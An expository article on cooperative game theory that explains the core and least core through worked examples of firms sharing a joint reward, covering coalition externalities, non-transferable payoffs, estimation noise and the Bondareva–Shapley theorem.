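# The Core and the Least Core: Testing Whether a Division of a Joint Reward Will Hold a Team Together

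## Joint rewards, coalitions and the definition of the core

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve by acting together and how their members might share the proceeds. One of its central ideas is the core, the set of divisions of a joint reward under which no subgroup could earn more on its own. Some joint ventures have many such divisions, some have exactly one and some have none. When there are none, theorists use the least core, the set of divisions that make the largest incentive any subgroup has to leave as small as possible.

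A "solution concept" is a rule that picks out certain divisions as acceptable outcomes. The core is one of several, and is probably the cooperative solution concept that economists use most, according to the American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007*, a tribute to one of the core's originators.

### A game with three firms

Suppose firms A, B and C can carry out a project together and earn 120 units of money. A and B could do a smaller version without C and earn 100. A and C could earn 80, and B and C could earn 70. No firm can earn anything alone.

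Each firm is a player, meaning a person, firm or other party that can join or leave a team. A coalition is any group of players, from a single firm to all three together, which is called the grand coalition. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total reward that S could secure by itself, so v(AB) = 100, v(C) = 0 and v(ABC) = 120. In *Cooperative Games*, a university lecture, Strass (2026) defines such a game as a set of players together with a function that gives every coalition a number. Three players can form seven coalitions, and ten players can form 1,023.

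In the three-firm game, separate groups never lose total value by merging. When C joins A and B, the total rises from 100 to 120, and it rises by more when B joins A and C or when A joins B and C. Games with this property are called superadditive, meaning that v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common. Superadditivity is a common assumption, but it does not always hold. In Strass's counterexample, two groups of programmers use rival text editors. Each group can finish its own part of a task in eight hours, but the merged group might not finish the whole task in that time.

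Superadditivity gives the three firms a good reason to work together, since no other arrangement earns as much as 120, but it does not determine who gets what. A division is a list of payments, one per player, that adds up to the value of the grand coalition. For a division x, x(S) is the total paid to the members of S.

### Testing a division

The obvious proposal is an equal split, (40, 40, 40). We can test it by comparing what each coalition S could earn on its own, v(S), with what its members would get in total, x(S). The difference, v(S) − x(S), is the coalition's excess. A positive excess is what the coalition would gain by leaving.

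| Coalition | Could earn alone, v(S) | Receives under (40, 40, 40) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| AB | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| AC | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| BC | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| ABC | 120 | 120 | 0 |

A and B would each be 10 better off than under the equal split if they dropped C, earned 100 together and took 50 each. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game*, say that a coalition blocks a list of payments if it could earn more alone than the list gives it. So AB blocks the equal split, with an excess of 20. A and C do not block it, because together they would earn only what the split already gives them.

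The core is the set of divisions that no coalition blocks. Formally, with N standing for the grand coalition, a list of payments x is in the core if

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The equation means that the players' shares add up to exactly the team's reward. The inequalities mean that no coalition has a positive excess. They also apply to single players, so nobody in a core division gets less than they could earn alone.

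Moving 20 from C to the other two firms changes the equal split to (50, 50, 20), which satisfies A and B. But A and C together now receive 70, and they could earn 80 on their own. The core of the three-firm game is empty because no division of 120 gives every pair at least what it could earn on its own.

If v(AB) falls from 100 to 90 and the other values stay the same, the core is no longer empty. A and B must now receive at least 90 of the 120, so C can have at most 30. A and C must receive at least 80, so B can have at most 40. B and C must receive at least 70, so A can have at most 50. These limits add up to exactly 120, so the firms can pay out the whole reward only by giving each firm its maximum, which is the division (50, 40, 30). This division is in the core because each pair receives exactly what it could earn alone and each single firm receives more than zero.

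The lecture notes *The Core* present this version of the game and credit it to James Kahan and Amnon Rapoport's 1984 book *Theories of Coalition Formation*. They also note that the core grows if the grand coalition's value rises and becomes empty if it falls. For example, (52, 42, 32) and (50, 40, 36) are both in the core when there is 126 to share, but no division is in the core when there is only 119.

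If two divisions are in the core, so is any weighted average of them. Strass proves this by showing that if two divisions each pay every coalition enough, their weighted averages do too. For three players, the core is therefore a point, a line segment or a solid polygon.

### Stability and fairness

The definition of the core does not require a division to be fair. In the two-player example in *The Core*, each player could earn 5 alone, and together they earn 20. The players are interchangeable, yet the core includes every division of the 20 from (5, 15) to (15, 5). A player who receives 5 may well feel cheated, but would not earn more by leaving.

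Strass gives a harsher example. A hundred shoemakers have each made one left shoe, 101 have each made one right shoe, and a pair sells for $10. Because there is one spare right shoe, the core contains a single division, in which every left-shoe owner gets $10 and every right-shoe owner gets nothing. If any right-shoe owner received even a dollar, the other 200 people could leave that person out, still sell a hundred pairs and keep the dollar. All 101 right-shoe owners can be left out this way, even though a hundred of their shoes are needed to earn the money.

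A division with a good claim to fairness can also be unstable. The best-known standard of fairness is the Shapley value, which pays each player its average marginal contribution over all orders of joining. Roth (2016), in *Lloyd Shapley*, describes its purpose as summarising how valuable it is to play the game from each position. In the three-firm game with v(AB) = 90, the firms can join in six orders. A adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, 90 when it joins B, 80 when it joins C, and 50 in each of the two orders where it comes last, so its average is 270/6 = 45. The same calculation gives B 40 and C 35. A and B then receive 85 between them but could earn 90 together, so they block. The only stable division moves 5 from C to A. People can reasonably disagree about whether C deserves that 5, and the core shows only that letting C keep it gives A and B a reason to leave.

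### The older definition, by domination

The test so far compares a group's pay with its earning power. An older approach compares one division with another. It goes back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which founded the field. One division dominates another if every member of some coalition S prefers it and S can enforce it, meaning that it pays S no more in total than v(S). In the original three-firm game, (50, 50, 20) dominates (40, 40, 40) because A and B both prefer it and can secure their combined 100 without C. The core is then the set of divisions that no other division dominates.

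One of the two definitions always implies the other. If a coalition can enforce something that all its members prefer, it was receiving less than v(S), so it had a positive excess. Conversely, if a coalition has a positive excess, we can try to build a dominating division by sharing the excess among its members and giving the outsiders whatever remains of v(N). That remainder might be very small, or even negative. Many authors compare only imputations, which are divisions that pay each player at least its solo value, and under that restriction the construction can fail.

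Llerena and Rafels, in *The set of undominated imputations and the core*, reproduce an example where the core defined by inequalities differs from the set of undominated imputations. Players 1 and 2 can earn 2 as a pair but nothing alone. Player 3 can earn 1 alone, and still only 1 when paired with either of them. All three together earn 2. The core by inequalities is empty, since the pair requires 2 and player 3 requires 1, but there is only 2 to divide. Yet no imputation dominates (1, 0, 1). Any imputation must give player 3 at least 1, which leaves at most 1 for players 1 and 2 together. They already have that much, so no imputation can give both of them more.

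The two definitions agree whenever, for every coalition S, the value of S plus the solo values of everyone outside S is at most v(N). All superadditive games meet this condition. The three-firm game meets it because 100 + 0 is less than 120, but the previous example does not because 2 + 1 is more than 2. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Core in the theory of games* treats the two definitions as one, which is correct for superadditive games but can be wrong for others. The inequalities are the better working definition because one can check a proposed division against them without searching through the alternatives.

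### Where the idea came from

The underlying idea is older than either formula. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth treated contracts as provisional. An auctioneer, for example, has a deal with the latest bidder until someone bids higher, and then "recontracts". Edgeworth called an agreement a final settlement if no recontracting among the people in the market could change it. With two traders, there is usually a range of final settlements. The History of Economic Thought Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract* explains that with three or more, two traders can block a proposal, which means rejecting it jointly by trading with each other and leaving everyone else out.

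Economists then largely forgot about it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed a different solution, the stable set. This is a set of divisions in which no division dominates another, and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it. At Princeton in the early 1950s, the mathematician Donald Gillies wrote a thesis on the properties of stable sets, including what they have in common. Every stable set contains the core, so the core first appeared as a part of stable sets. Shubik (2017), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, recalls pointing out to Lloyd Shapley, a fellow student, that the set of undominated divisions was essentially already in Edgeworth's work. Shubik believes that Shapley named the core.

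Who gets credit for the core depends on which step in its development is being dated. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, traces the modern core to a 1952 note by Shapley and to Gillies's thesis. Roth mentions a 1953 contribution by Shapley that other writers often cite as an early treatment of the core as a solution in its own right. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley defined it first, in 1955, and that the usual attribution to Gillies is a mistake. Shubik's memoir, which he admits is biased, suggests that the dates differ because the core became a separate solution concept gradually, sometime between 1952 and 1959, as the Princeton group worked out what they were saying to one another.

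### What the definition assumes

Many economists of the 1950s rejected this approach, and Shubik records their main objection. A single number v(S) makes sense only if the members of S can split their reward in any way they like, and if a unit of it is worth the same to whoever receives it. This assumption is called transferable utility, and critics mocked it as belief in a magic "utility pill". It is mild for three firms dividing cash, but much stronger for a team whose reward is a prize awarded in one person's name. Edgeworth's model of traders swapping goods did not assume transferable utility, and Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf showed in 1963 that the main results about cores in markets hold without it.

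Agreements must also be binding. Strass uses this requirement to distinguish cooperative games from the rest of game theory, where players may cooperate but cannot commit themselves. In the original game, A and B could reject the equal split and leave to share their 100 equally. C would then have nothing, and could offer A 60 of the 80 that A and C can earn together. A would prefer this to 50, so if A were free to accept, B would have reason to hesitate before leaving. The core test does not consider C's offer, because it assumes A and B can commit to their agreement. They can block the equal split because together they can earn more than the 80 it gives them.

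The core assumes that a group compares only its own pay with its own value, ignoring envy, loyalty and the trouble of leaving. A gain of one cent therefore blocks a division just as a gain of 20 does. The ε-core relaxes this by disregarding every excess up to some amount ε. The core also assumes that v(S) does not depend on what the players outside S do, which is a strong assumption for real firms. If C stayed in the market and undercut its former partners, A and B might earn 90 without C rather than 100, and at 90 the three firms have a stable division after all.

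## Setting the value of each group that could leave

Whether the three firms had a stable division depended on whether A and B could earn 100 or 90 without C. Such a number usually has to be forecast, because the coalition has never existed. The forecast depends on what A and B would take with them and what C would do next.

Contracts and property largely determine what a group keeps when it leaves. Suppose the project runs on software that C owns. If A and B could keep using it, v(AB) = 100 may be right. If they had to replace it at a cost of 15, v(AB) would be 85, and the division (50, 40, 30), which they would block if v(AB) were 100, would be in the core. An exit penalty works the same way, and one can either deduct it from v(S) or treat it as the ε of the ε-core. The test excludes any coalition that cannot form, for example because the law forbids it.

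The response of the people left behind is harder to determine. Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, describes v(S) as a summary of an underlying game in which everyone inside and outside the coalition chooses what to do. When the outsiders' choices affect what S earns, setting a single number for v(S) requires an assumption about those choices. Chander and Tulkens, in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, faced this problem with cross-border pollution, where a country's gain from quitting an agreement depends on whether the others keep cutting their emissions.

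### One market under three assumptions

Three identical firms sell the same product and have no costs. If they sell Q units in total, the price is P = 12 − Q. Acting as one firm, they earn the most, 36, by selling 6 units at a price of 6.

Now suppose two rival groups each choose the output that is best given the other's, which economists call Cournot competition. A group that sells q while its rival sells q′ earns (12 − q − q′)q, which is highest at q = (12 − q′)/2. This condition holds for both groups when each sells 4, so the price is 4 and each earns 16. With three rivals, each sells 3 at a price of 3 and earns 9. In general, each of k rival groups earns 144/(k + 1)². Abe and Funaki (2018) point out in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities* that only the number of groups matters here. Two firms that merge become one seller and together earn what a single firm would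 earn in their place.

The grand coalition has 36 to divide, and A is considering what it could get by leaving. The standard assumptions about what B and C would then do are named with Greek letters.

Under α, the outsiders do whatever harms the departing group most. B and C could put 12 units on the market and drive the price to zero, so A is guaranteed nothing. A pair of firms is guaranteed nothing either, since the third could drive the price to zero by itself. Every division without negative payments is then in the core, including (0, 18, 18). Chan considers such threats hardly credible, and B and C would indeed earn nothing while carrying out theirs.

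Under γ, the outsiders split into single firms. A leaving alone would face two rivals and earn 9, while A and B leaving together would face only C and earn 16. The division (12, 12, 12) is in the core because each firm gets 12 instead of the 9 it could earn alone, and each pair gets 24 instead of 16.

Under δ, the outsiders stay together, so if A left, it would face one rival and earn 16. The same holds for B and C. The three firms can therefore claim 48 in total, but there is only 36 to divide, so the core is empty.

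| Outsiders' response | One firm could earn | Two firms could earn | Core divisions of the 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do their worst (α) | 0 | 0 | All without negative payments |
| Split into singles (γ) | 9 | 16 | All that pay each firm at least 9 |
| Stay together (δ) | 16 | 16 | None |

A two-firm merger is also unstable under δ. If A and B merge and compete with C, they have 16 to share, so at least one gets less than the 9 it could earn by leaving. Having no merger is unstable too, because each firm earns 9 and would do better in a three-way merger that paid each of them 12. Abe and Funaki show that in this kind of market, with three or more firms, no arrangement is stable if firms that leave expect all the others to stay in their current groups.

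*Stable Coalition Structures* (Abe, 2019) describes two rules for forming coalitions, γ and δ, which Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz introduced in 1983. Under both rules, each player names the coalition it wants to join. Suppose players 1 and 2 name the coalition of all three, but player 3 names only 2 and 3. Under the γ rule, a coalition needs the agreement of every member, so all three players end up alone. Under the δ rule, players who named the same coalition stay together, so 1 and 2 form a pair. A joint-venture agreement can imitate the γ rule by dissolving the venture when any member leaves, or the δ rule by letting the remaining members carry on. In the market above, only the dissolution clause makes equal shares stable, provided B and C do not then sign a new agreement.

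### What the outsiders would want to do

B and C would have no reason to sign one, because together they would earn 16, or 8 each, but as separate firms they would earn 9 each. A would therefore leave expecting 16 and end up with 9, less than the 12 it gave up. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, notes that the usual assumptions about outsiders ignore the outsiders' own interests. She proposes modeling the bargaining and working out how they would respond in equilibrium. Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, defends γ on similar grounds. He argues that if coalitions can freely merge and break apart, and care about where the process ends rather than the next payoff, the people left behind do best by splitting up.

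In larger markets, though, the firms left behind can earn more immediately by staying together. If one firm leaves a group of six, the remaining five would earn 3.2 each by staying together and about 2.9 each by splitting. Chander's argument does not rest on immediate profits, but someone who doubts that the five would look so far ahead has reason to take δ seriously. However, the five might not stay together for long, since any one of them could leave in turn and earn 9 if the other four stayed together.

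The core is not always empty under the δ assumption. Chan lets firms have different costs and finds that the γ-core is never empty, while the δ-core is empty when there are very many firms. With at least three firms, the δ-core is also empty if demand is very strong or costs are almost the same. Suppose B and C each have a cost of 3 per unit and A still has none. The grand coalition would have A produce everything and still earn 36. By Chan's profit formula, A could earn 25 against B and C together, while B or C could earn only 4 against the other two. These amounts add up to 33, which is less than 36, and the division (26, 5, 5) is in the core.

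A firm might also have no idea what the others would do. *Cooperative oligopoly games* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011) assumes that a departing group regards every regrouping of the outsiders as equally likely. In the original market, A would see a 50 percent chance that B and C stay together, and would have to choose its output before finding out. It could then expect about 12.46, slightly more than its equal share of 12, so the core is empty. Equal shares would survive if A put the chance of B and C staying together below about 43 percent. The paper finds that the core is empty for three to ten identical firms and non-empty for eleven or more. At eleven, a firm that left this market would expect about 3.25 and its equal share is about 3.27, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that all regroupings are equally likely.

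In all these Cournot examples, a merger among outsiders reduces competition and helps everyone else, which economists call a positive externality. A merger can also hurt outsiders, which is a negative externality. Abe and Funaki describe five firms in a market where the lowest price wins all the customers and larger groups have lower costs. A group of s firms has a unit cost of 6 − s, and customers buy 12 − p units at price p. If three firms left together, their unit cost would be 3. If the other two stayed together, with a unit cost of 4, the three could charge no more than 4 and would earn 8. If the other two split, their unit costs would rise to 5, and the three could charge 5 and earn 14, so here staying together is the harsher response. In *Coalitional Games for Transmitter Cooperation in MIMO Multiple Access Channels*, a paper on wireless transmitters sharing a channel, Yerramalli,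 Jain and Mitra (2012) explain that under negative externalities any division that is stable when outsiders split is also stable when they stay together. In the Cournot market, any division that is stable when outsiders stay together is also stable when they split.

So neither γ nor δ is always the cautious choice. A team that cannot predict how outsiders will regroup can give each coalition its value under the regrouping that is best for that coalition. Abe and Funaki call the resulting core the optimistic core. It is the smallest of the cores that differ only in how outsiders regroup, so a division that passes this test also passes the others. In the three-firm market, no division passes it.

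Effects on outsiders also weaken the case for forming the grand coalition. In one of Montero's examples, three players earn 3 each if they stay separate. Any two can merge and earn 7, which leaves the third with nothing, and all three together earn 8. Whenever two groups merge, they earn more than they did apart, so the game is superadditive in the sense that applies here. Yet the total is highest, at 9, when nobody merges, because the outsider loses 3 in the first merger while the pair gains only 1.

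### Rewards that cannot be split freely

The members of a coalition can usually divide money as they like, but co-authors cannot transfer reputation to one another, and some partnerships pay by a fixed scale. For these cases theorists replace the number v(S) with a set V(S), which contains every combination of payoffs that S could secure for its members. A coalition S blocks an outcome if some combination in V(S) would make all its members better off. The core consists of the outcomes available to the grand coalition that no coalition blocks. An option that would give one member 50 more and another 1 less is no longer a reason for a coalition to leave, because the first member cannot compensate the second.

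Herbert Scarf showed that a game without side payments has a non-empty core if it is balanced, and Shapley (1972) gave a new proof in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*. The definition of a balanced game uses balanced weights, which are non-negative weights on coalitions such that the weights of the coalitions containing any given player add up to 1. With three players, weights of ½ on each pair and 0 on every other coalition are balanced, because each player belongs to two pairs. A game is balanced if the grand coalition can secure a list of payoffs, one per player, whenever every coalition with a positive weight can secure its own members' payoffs. This must hold for every list and every set of balanced weights.

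The original three-firm game fails this test even though its payoffs are transferable. Each pair can secure its part of the list (55, 45, 25), since A and B can earn 100, A and C 80, and B and C 70, but the grand coalition would need 125 and has only 120. When payoffs are not transferable, Scarf's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails it may still have a stable outcome.

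Sometimes players choose only whom to work with, because each member's pay or credit is fixed once a team forms. In these hedonic games, each player ranks the teams they could belong to. An outcome is a coalition structure, a split of all the players into separate teams. A coalition blocks it if every member would rather be in that coalition than in their current team. Abe notes that in most hedonic games, players don't care how the other teams are made up, in which case the differences between α, γ and δ disappear.

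Suppose a rule forces our three firms to share equally within any team they form. A and B would get 50 each as a pair, A and C would get 40 each, B and C would get 35 each, and all three together would get 40 each. A and B both get the most from their pair, so they form it and neither will join C. This arrangement is stable, whereas the same game had no stable outcome when the firms could divide the reward freely. However, the firms earn a total of 100, which is 20 less than all three could earn together.

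The economists Suryapratim Banerjee, Hideo Konishi and Tayfun Sönmez turned this reasoning into a general condition in 2001. A group's top coalition is a team of its players who all like that team at least as much as any other they could form within the group. If every group of players has a top coalition, the core is non-empty. Forming the top coalition of all the players, setting it aside, and repeating with whoever remains produces a stable split. Nobody in the first team can gain by leaving, so members of the second can gain only by recruiting someone from the first, who would refuse. The same argument applies to each later team.

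The condition fails when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A prefers working with B to working with C, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B. Each player prefers being in either pair to being in the full team, and the full team to being alone. Whichever pair forms, one of its members would rather work with the player left out, who would accept.

### Allowing for error in the estimates

Even a good assumption about outsiders gives only an estimate of a coalition's value. Li and Conitzer (2015), in *Cooperative Game Solution Concepts that Maximize Stability under Noise*, object that the core does not distinguish barely stable divisions from those with a comfortable margin. Suppose v(N) is known and every other v(S) could be wrong by up to η in either direction. A coalition's true excess could then be up to η higher than estimated, so a division is safe only if every smaller coalition's estimated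 excess is −η or lower.

The three-firm game with v(AB) = 90 has only one core division, (50, 40, 30), which gives every pair an excess of exactly zero. If A and B could really earn 91, the core would be empty. By contrast, in the Cournot market under γ, the division (12, 12, 12) gives each single firm an excess of −3 and each pair an excess of −8, so it stays in the core despite errors of up to 3. No other division tolerates errors that large, because any other would pay some firm less than 12. But replacing γ with δ raises a single firm's value from 9 to 16, so the guess about whether two rivals would stay together matters more here than a moderate mistake in a sales forecast.

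If v(N) could also be up to η below its estimate, the team might have to cut its payments, and in the worst case the whole cut would fall on one coalition. Even then, no smaller coalition would gain by leaving if each has an estimated excess of −2η or lower.

Li and Conitzer interpret the error in two ways. Members of a new team may not know what they could earn in smaller groups until they have worked together for months. Or a group may have its own opinion of its value and will leave if it thinks it could earn more, even if it is wrong. Under the second interpretation, whoever sets the payments should estimate what each group believes it could earn, including any overconfidence.

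When no division is safe against every possible error, the team can look for the one most likely to hold. Li and Conitzer prove that any division in the least core is the most likely to hold if the estimates for all coalitions are too high or too low by the same amount. They concede that one would expect coalitions with larger values to have larger errors. The result can also fail when errors are independent. In their example, two players who are expected to earn nothing alone have 2 to share. Suppose a player who gets 2 will certainly stay, one who gets 1 will stay with probability 0.7, and one who gets nothing will stay with probability 0.5. The equal split is the only division in the least core, and it holds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A division that gives everything to one player holds with probability 0.5.

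## Testing whether any stable division exists

Once a team has a value for every coalition, it can start testing whether a core division exists by working out how much money it would take to satisfy every coalition, ignoring for the moment how much it has to divide. This is more reliable than trial and error, in which the team proposes a division, finds a coalition that blocks it, raises that coalition's pay and tries again. In the original three-firm game, that search would never end, and even a thousand failed proposals would not prove that no core division exists.

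### The smallest total that satisfies everyone

Suppose the payments can add up to any amount. To find the cheapest payments that leave no coalition with a positive excess, we solve this problem:

minimize x(N)

subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

This is a linear program, meaning the unknown payments appear only in sums, multiplied by fixed numbers. One of the conditions is x(N) ≥ v(N), so the minimum cannot be less than v(N). Lecture notes hosted by Queen Mary University of London use the fact that the core is non-empty exactly when the minimum equals v(N). When they are equal, any payments that achieve the minimum are a core division. If the minimum is higher, satisfying every coalition would take more than the team earns.

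In the three-firm game, write a, b and c for the payments to A, B and C. The pairs require

a + b ≥ 100, a + c ≥ 80 and b + c ≥ 70.

Adding these inequalities gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 250, so the total must be at least 125. The payments (55, 45, 25) add up to exactly 125 and satisfy every coalition, so 125 is the minimum. The firms have only 120, so the core is empty. The shortfall of 5 is the smallest subsidy that would make a stable division possible.

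### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

The same trick works for any game. Choose a weight δ(S) of zero or more for each coalition, multiply each inequality x(S) ≥ v(S) by its weight, and add up the results:

Σ δ(S)x(S) ≥ Σ δ(S)v(S).

On the left, each player's payment appears once for every coalition the player belongs to, multiplied by that coalition's weight. If the weights are balanced, they add up to 1 for each player, so the left side is simply x(N). Every set of balanced weights therefore gives a lower limit on the cost of satisfying everyone. Finding the highest such limit is another linear program, called the dual of the original one:

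maximize Σ δ(S)v(S)

subject to δ(S) ≥ 0 for every coalition S, and Σ δ(S) = 1 for every player, summing over the coalitions that contain that player.

The original program has one unknown per player and one condition per coalition, while the dual has one unknown per coalition and one condition per player, plus the requirement that no weight be negative.

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem uses the dual to characterize the games that have a stable division:

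The core is non-empty if and only if Σ δ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N) for every set of balanced weights.

Olga Bondareva published this result in Russian in 1963. Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, reached it independently and called games that meet the condition "balanced". Scarf's related condition for games without side payments is only sufficient for a stable division to exist, while the condition here, for games with transferable payoffs, is also necessary.

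To prove one direction, suppose x is a core division. Then x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. Multiplying each inequality by its balanced weight δ(S) and adding the results gives x(N) ≥ Σ δ(S)v(S). Since x is a division, x(N) = v(N), so the total Σ δ(S)v(S) cannot exceed v(N) for any set of balanced weights. Finding one set whose total does exceed v(N) therefore proves that the core is empty.

For the other direction, suppose that no set of balanced weights gives more than v(N). We need to show that some division satisfies everyone. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two programs have the same optimal value if each has a solution that meets its conditions. Both have one here, because large enough payments to every player satisfy all the coalitions, and a weight of 1 on the grand coalition and 0 on every other coalition is balanced and gives v(N). The smallest total that satisfies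 everyone is therefore v(N), and the payments that achieve it are in the core.

We can show that the two values are equal by starting with payments x that give every coalition at least its value at the smallest possible total. Some coalitions receive exactly their value, and the rest receive more. A small change to the payments that takes nothing away from the coalitions receiving exactly their value cannot lower the total, because otherwise a smaller total would have satisfied every coalition. By Farkas's lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, x(N) is therefore a weighted sum of the payments x(S) to those coalitions, with no negative weights. The weights are balanced because each player's payment appears exactly once in x(N). Since each of those coalitions receives exactly v(S), the weighted sum of their values equals the smallest total. In the three-firm game, the three pairs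 receive exactly their values at (55, 45, 25), and the total is half the sum of what the pairs receive.

According to *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* (2022), Bondareva used the duality theorem and Shapley used a different method, but both proofs rely on the separating hyperplane theorem. In its simplest form, this theorem guarantees that a flat surface can separate two convex sets that do not meet.

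### Balanced weights as shared time

Balanced weights can be read as a timetable in which each player divides one unit of time among the coalitions it belongs to. If the members of S each spend a fraction δ(S) of their time in S, that coalition earns δ(S)v(S). The weights are balanced when every player's time adds up to exactly one unit. In the three-firm game, each firm can spend half its time with each of the others. A and B then earn 50, A and C earn 40, and B and C earn 35, for a total of 125. By the theorem, a stable division exists exactly when no such timetable earns more than having everyone work together all the time.

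Splitting the players into separate teams is a special case, in which each player spends all its time in one team and every team has a weight of 1. Checking only these splits can miss an empty core. *On the formation of steady coalitions* (Laplace Mermoud, 2024) gives an example in which any two of three players earn 0.8, all three earn 1, and a player alone earns nothing. No split into smaller teams earns more than 0.8. But if every player spends half its time with each of the others, the three pairs earn 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total. This is more than the 1 that all three earn together, so the core is empty.

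The timetable is not always a workable plan. Any two of the three pairs share a member, so no two pairs can meet at the same time, and giving each pair half a year would take eighteen months. More realistically, each firm could assign half its staff to each of its two projects, but half a project may not earn half the money. These practical problems don't affect the theorem, because the proof uses the weights only to multiply inequalities.

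### The condition for three players

With three players, we can derive the whole test without duality. Suppose that each player earns 0 alone and no coalition has a negative value. Players 2 and 3 receive at least v(23) exactly when player 1 receives at most v(N) − v(23). The other pairs limit players 3 and 2 in the same way. Each player must therefore get between 0 and some upper limit, and payments within these ranges can add up to anything from 0 to the sum of the limits. A core division exists if no limit is negative and the limits add up to at least v(N). The sum of the limits is 3v(N) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23), so the conditions are

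v(N) ≥ v(12), v(N) ≥ v(13), v(N) ≥ v(23), and v(N) ≥ ½[v(12) + v(13) + v(23)].

In the three-firm game, the limits are 50 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. These add up to 110, so any division of 120 gives at least one firm more than its limit. If v(AB) falls to 90, half the sum of the pairs' values is exactly 120, so the core contains only one division.

Grabisch (2021), in *Cooperative Game Theory*, gives an example that passes the test. Three cities want to connect to a power plant. Connecting separately would cost them 100, 140 and 130, but by sharing lines they can all connect for 150, which saves 220. Cities 1 and 2 could save 90 as a pair, cities 1 and 3 could save 100, and cities 2 and 3 could save 120. Half the sum of these savings is 155, well below 220, so the core contains many divisions. In one of them, city 1 saves 100 and pays nothing, while cities 2 and 3 pay the full 150, the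 same as they would pay without city 1.

Grabisch also gives a game with no stable division, in which any two of three players can win a prize worth 1 by majority vote. A stable division would have to total at least 1.5, half the sum of the pairs' values, but there is only 1 to divide.

The same kind of failure can occur in larger groups. The Queen Mary notes describe an expedition that has found treasure. Any two members can carry one piece home, so five people can carry two pieces. There are ten possible pairs, and each person belongs to four of them, so weights of ¼ on every pair are balanced. The weighted total is 2.5 pieces, which is more than two, so the core is empty. With n people, the weights are 1/(n − 1) and the total is n/2. If n is odd, the expedition can carry only (n − 1)/2 pieces, which is half a piece less than the total, so the core is again empty. If n is even and at least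 four, the core contains only the equal split, in which each person gets half a piece.

### A failure that is harder to see

With four players, an empty core can be much less obvious. Suppose all four earn 60 together. Player 1 can earn 30 with any one of the others, and players 2, 3 and 4 can earn 48 together. Every other coalition has the lowest value allowed by monotonicity, which means that adding a member never reduces a coalition's value. So coalitions 123, 124 and 134 are worth 30 each, and the remaining pairs and single players are worth 0.

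Everyone working together seems a clear improvement on any alternative. The best split into separate teams puts player 1 alone and the other three together, and it earns only 48. Yet the core is empty, as these weights show:

| Coalition | Value | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 1/3 | 10 |
| 13 | 30 | 1/3 | 10 |
| 14 | 30 | 1/3 | 10 |
| 234 | 48 | 2/3 | 32 |
| Total | | | 62 |

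Player 1 belongs to the three pairs, whose weights add up to 1. Each of the other players belongs to one pair and to 234, whose weights also add up to 1. The weights are therefore balanced, and the weighted total is 62, more than 60. *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics* (Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter, 2023) lists this pattern of weights among its basic examples.

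We can also find the conflict by working through the payments. Players 2, 3 and 4 must receive at least 48 of the 60, so player 1 can have at most 12. But each of the others must then receive at least 18 to bring their pair with player 1 up to 30. That totals 54, leaving only 6 for player 1. Lowering player 1's pay makes the shortfall worse, because each unit taken from player 1 requires another unit for each of the other three. The smallest total that meets all these requirements is 62, with payments of (14, 16, 16, 16).

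Both this game and the original three-firm game are superadditive, so superadditivity does not guarantee a non-empty core. It guarantees only that separate teams cannot earn more in total than the grand coalition. In both games the conflict comes from overlapping coalitions. Players 2, 3 and 4 each need enough pay to make up for what they could earn with player 1, but player 1 can work with only one of them at a time.

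Superadditivity shortens the test. Bachrach and colleagues use a result from Shapley's 1967 paper that in a superadditive game, we need to check only balanced weights in which every two coalitions with positive weight share a member. If two coalitions with no common member both have positive weight, we can subtract the smaller weight from both and add it to the weight of their union. The weights remain balanced, and the total does not fall, because merging the coalitions never loses value. For three players, this leaves only the condition on half the sum of the pairs' values.

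Estimated values may not be superadditive, so a team should check simple splits into separate groups before looking for fractional weights. *On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) describes four companies that commission a market study and conclude that all four should cooperate. The study puts their joint profit at 100, but the core is empty. Company 1 would earn 32 alone and the other three would earn 88 together, for a total of 120, which is 20 more than all four would earn by cooperating. The companies therefore have reason to question whether to form the grand coalition at all, as well as how to divide the 100.

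### Minimal balanced collections

There are infinitely many sets of balanced weights, but we need to check only a finite number. A balanced collection is a group of coalitions that can all have positive weights in a set of balanced weights. It is minimal if no smaller selection of its coalitions is balanced. The three pairs in the three-firm game form a minimal balanced collection, because removing any pair makes it impossible to balance the others.

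Any other set of balanced weights is an average of weights on minimal collections. For example, weights of ¼ on each pair of firms and ½ on each single firm are halfway between weights of ½ on the pairs, which give a total of 125, and weights of 1 on the single firms, which give 0. The total for the example weights is therefore 62.5. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so if any balanced weights give more than v(N), the weights on some minimal collection do too. Geometrically, the balanced weights form a solid with flat faces whose corners are the weights on minimal collections, and a linear function on such a solid always reaches its maximum at a corner.

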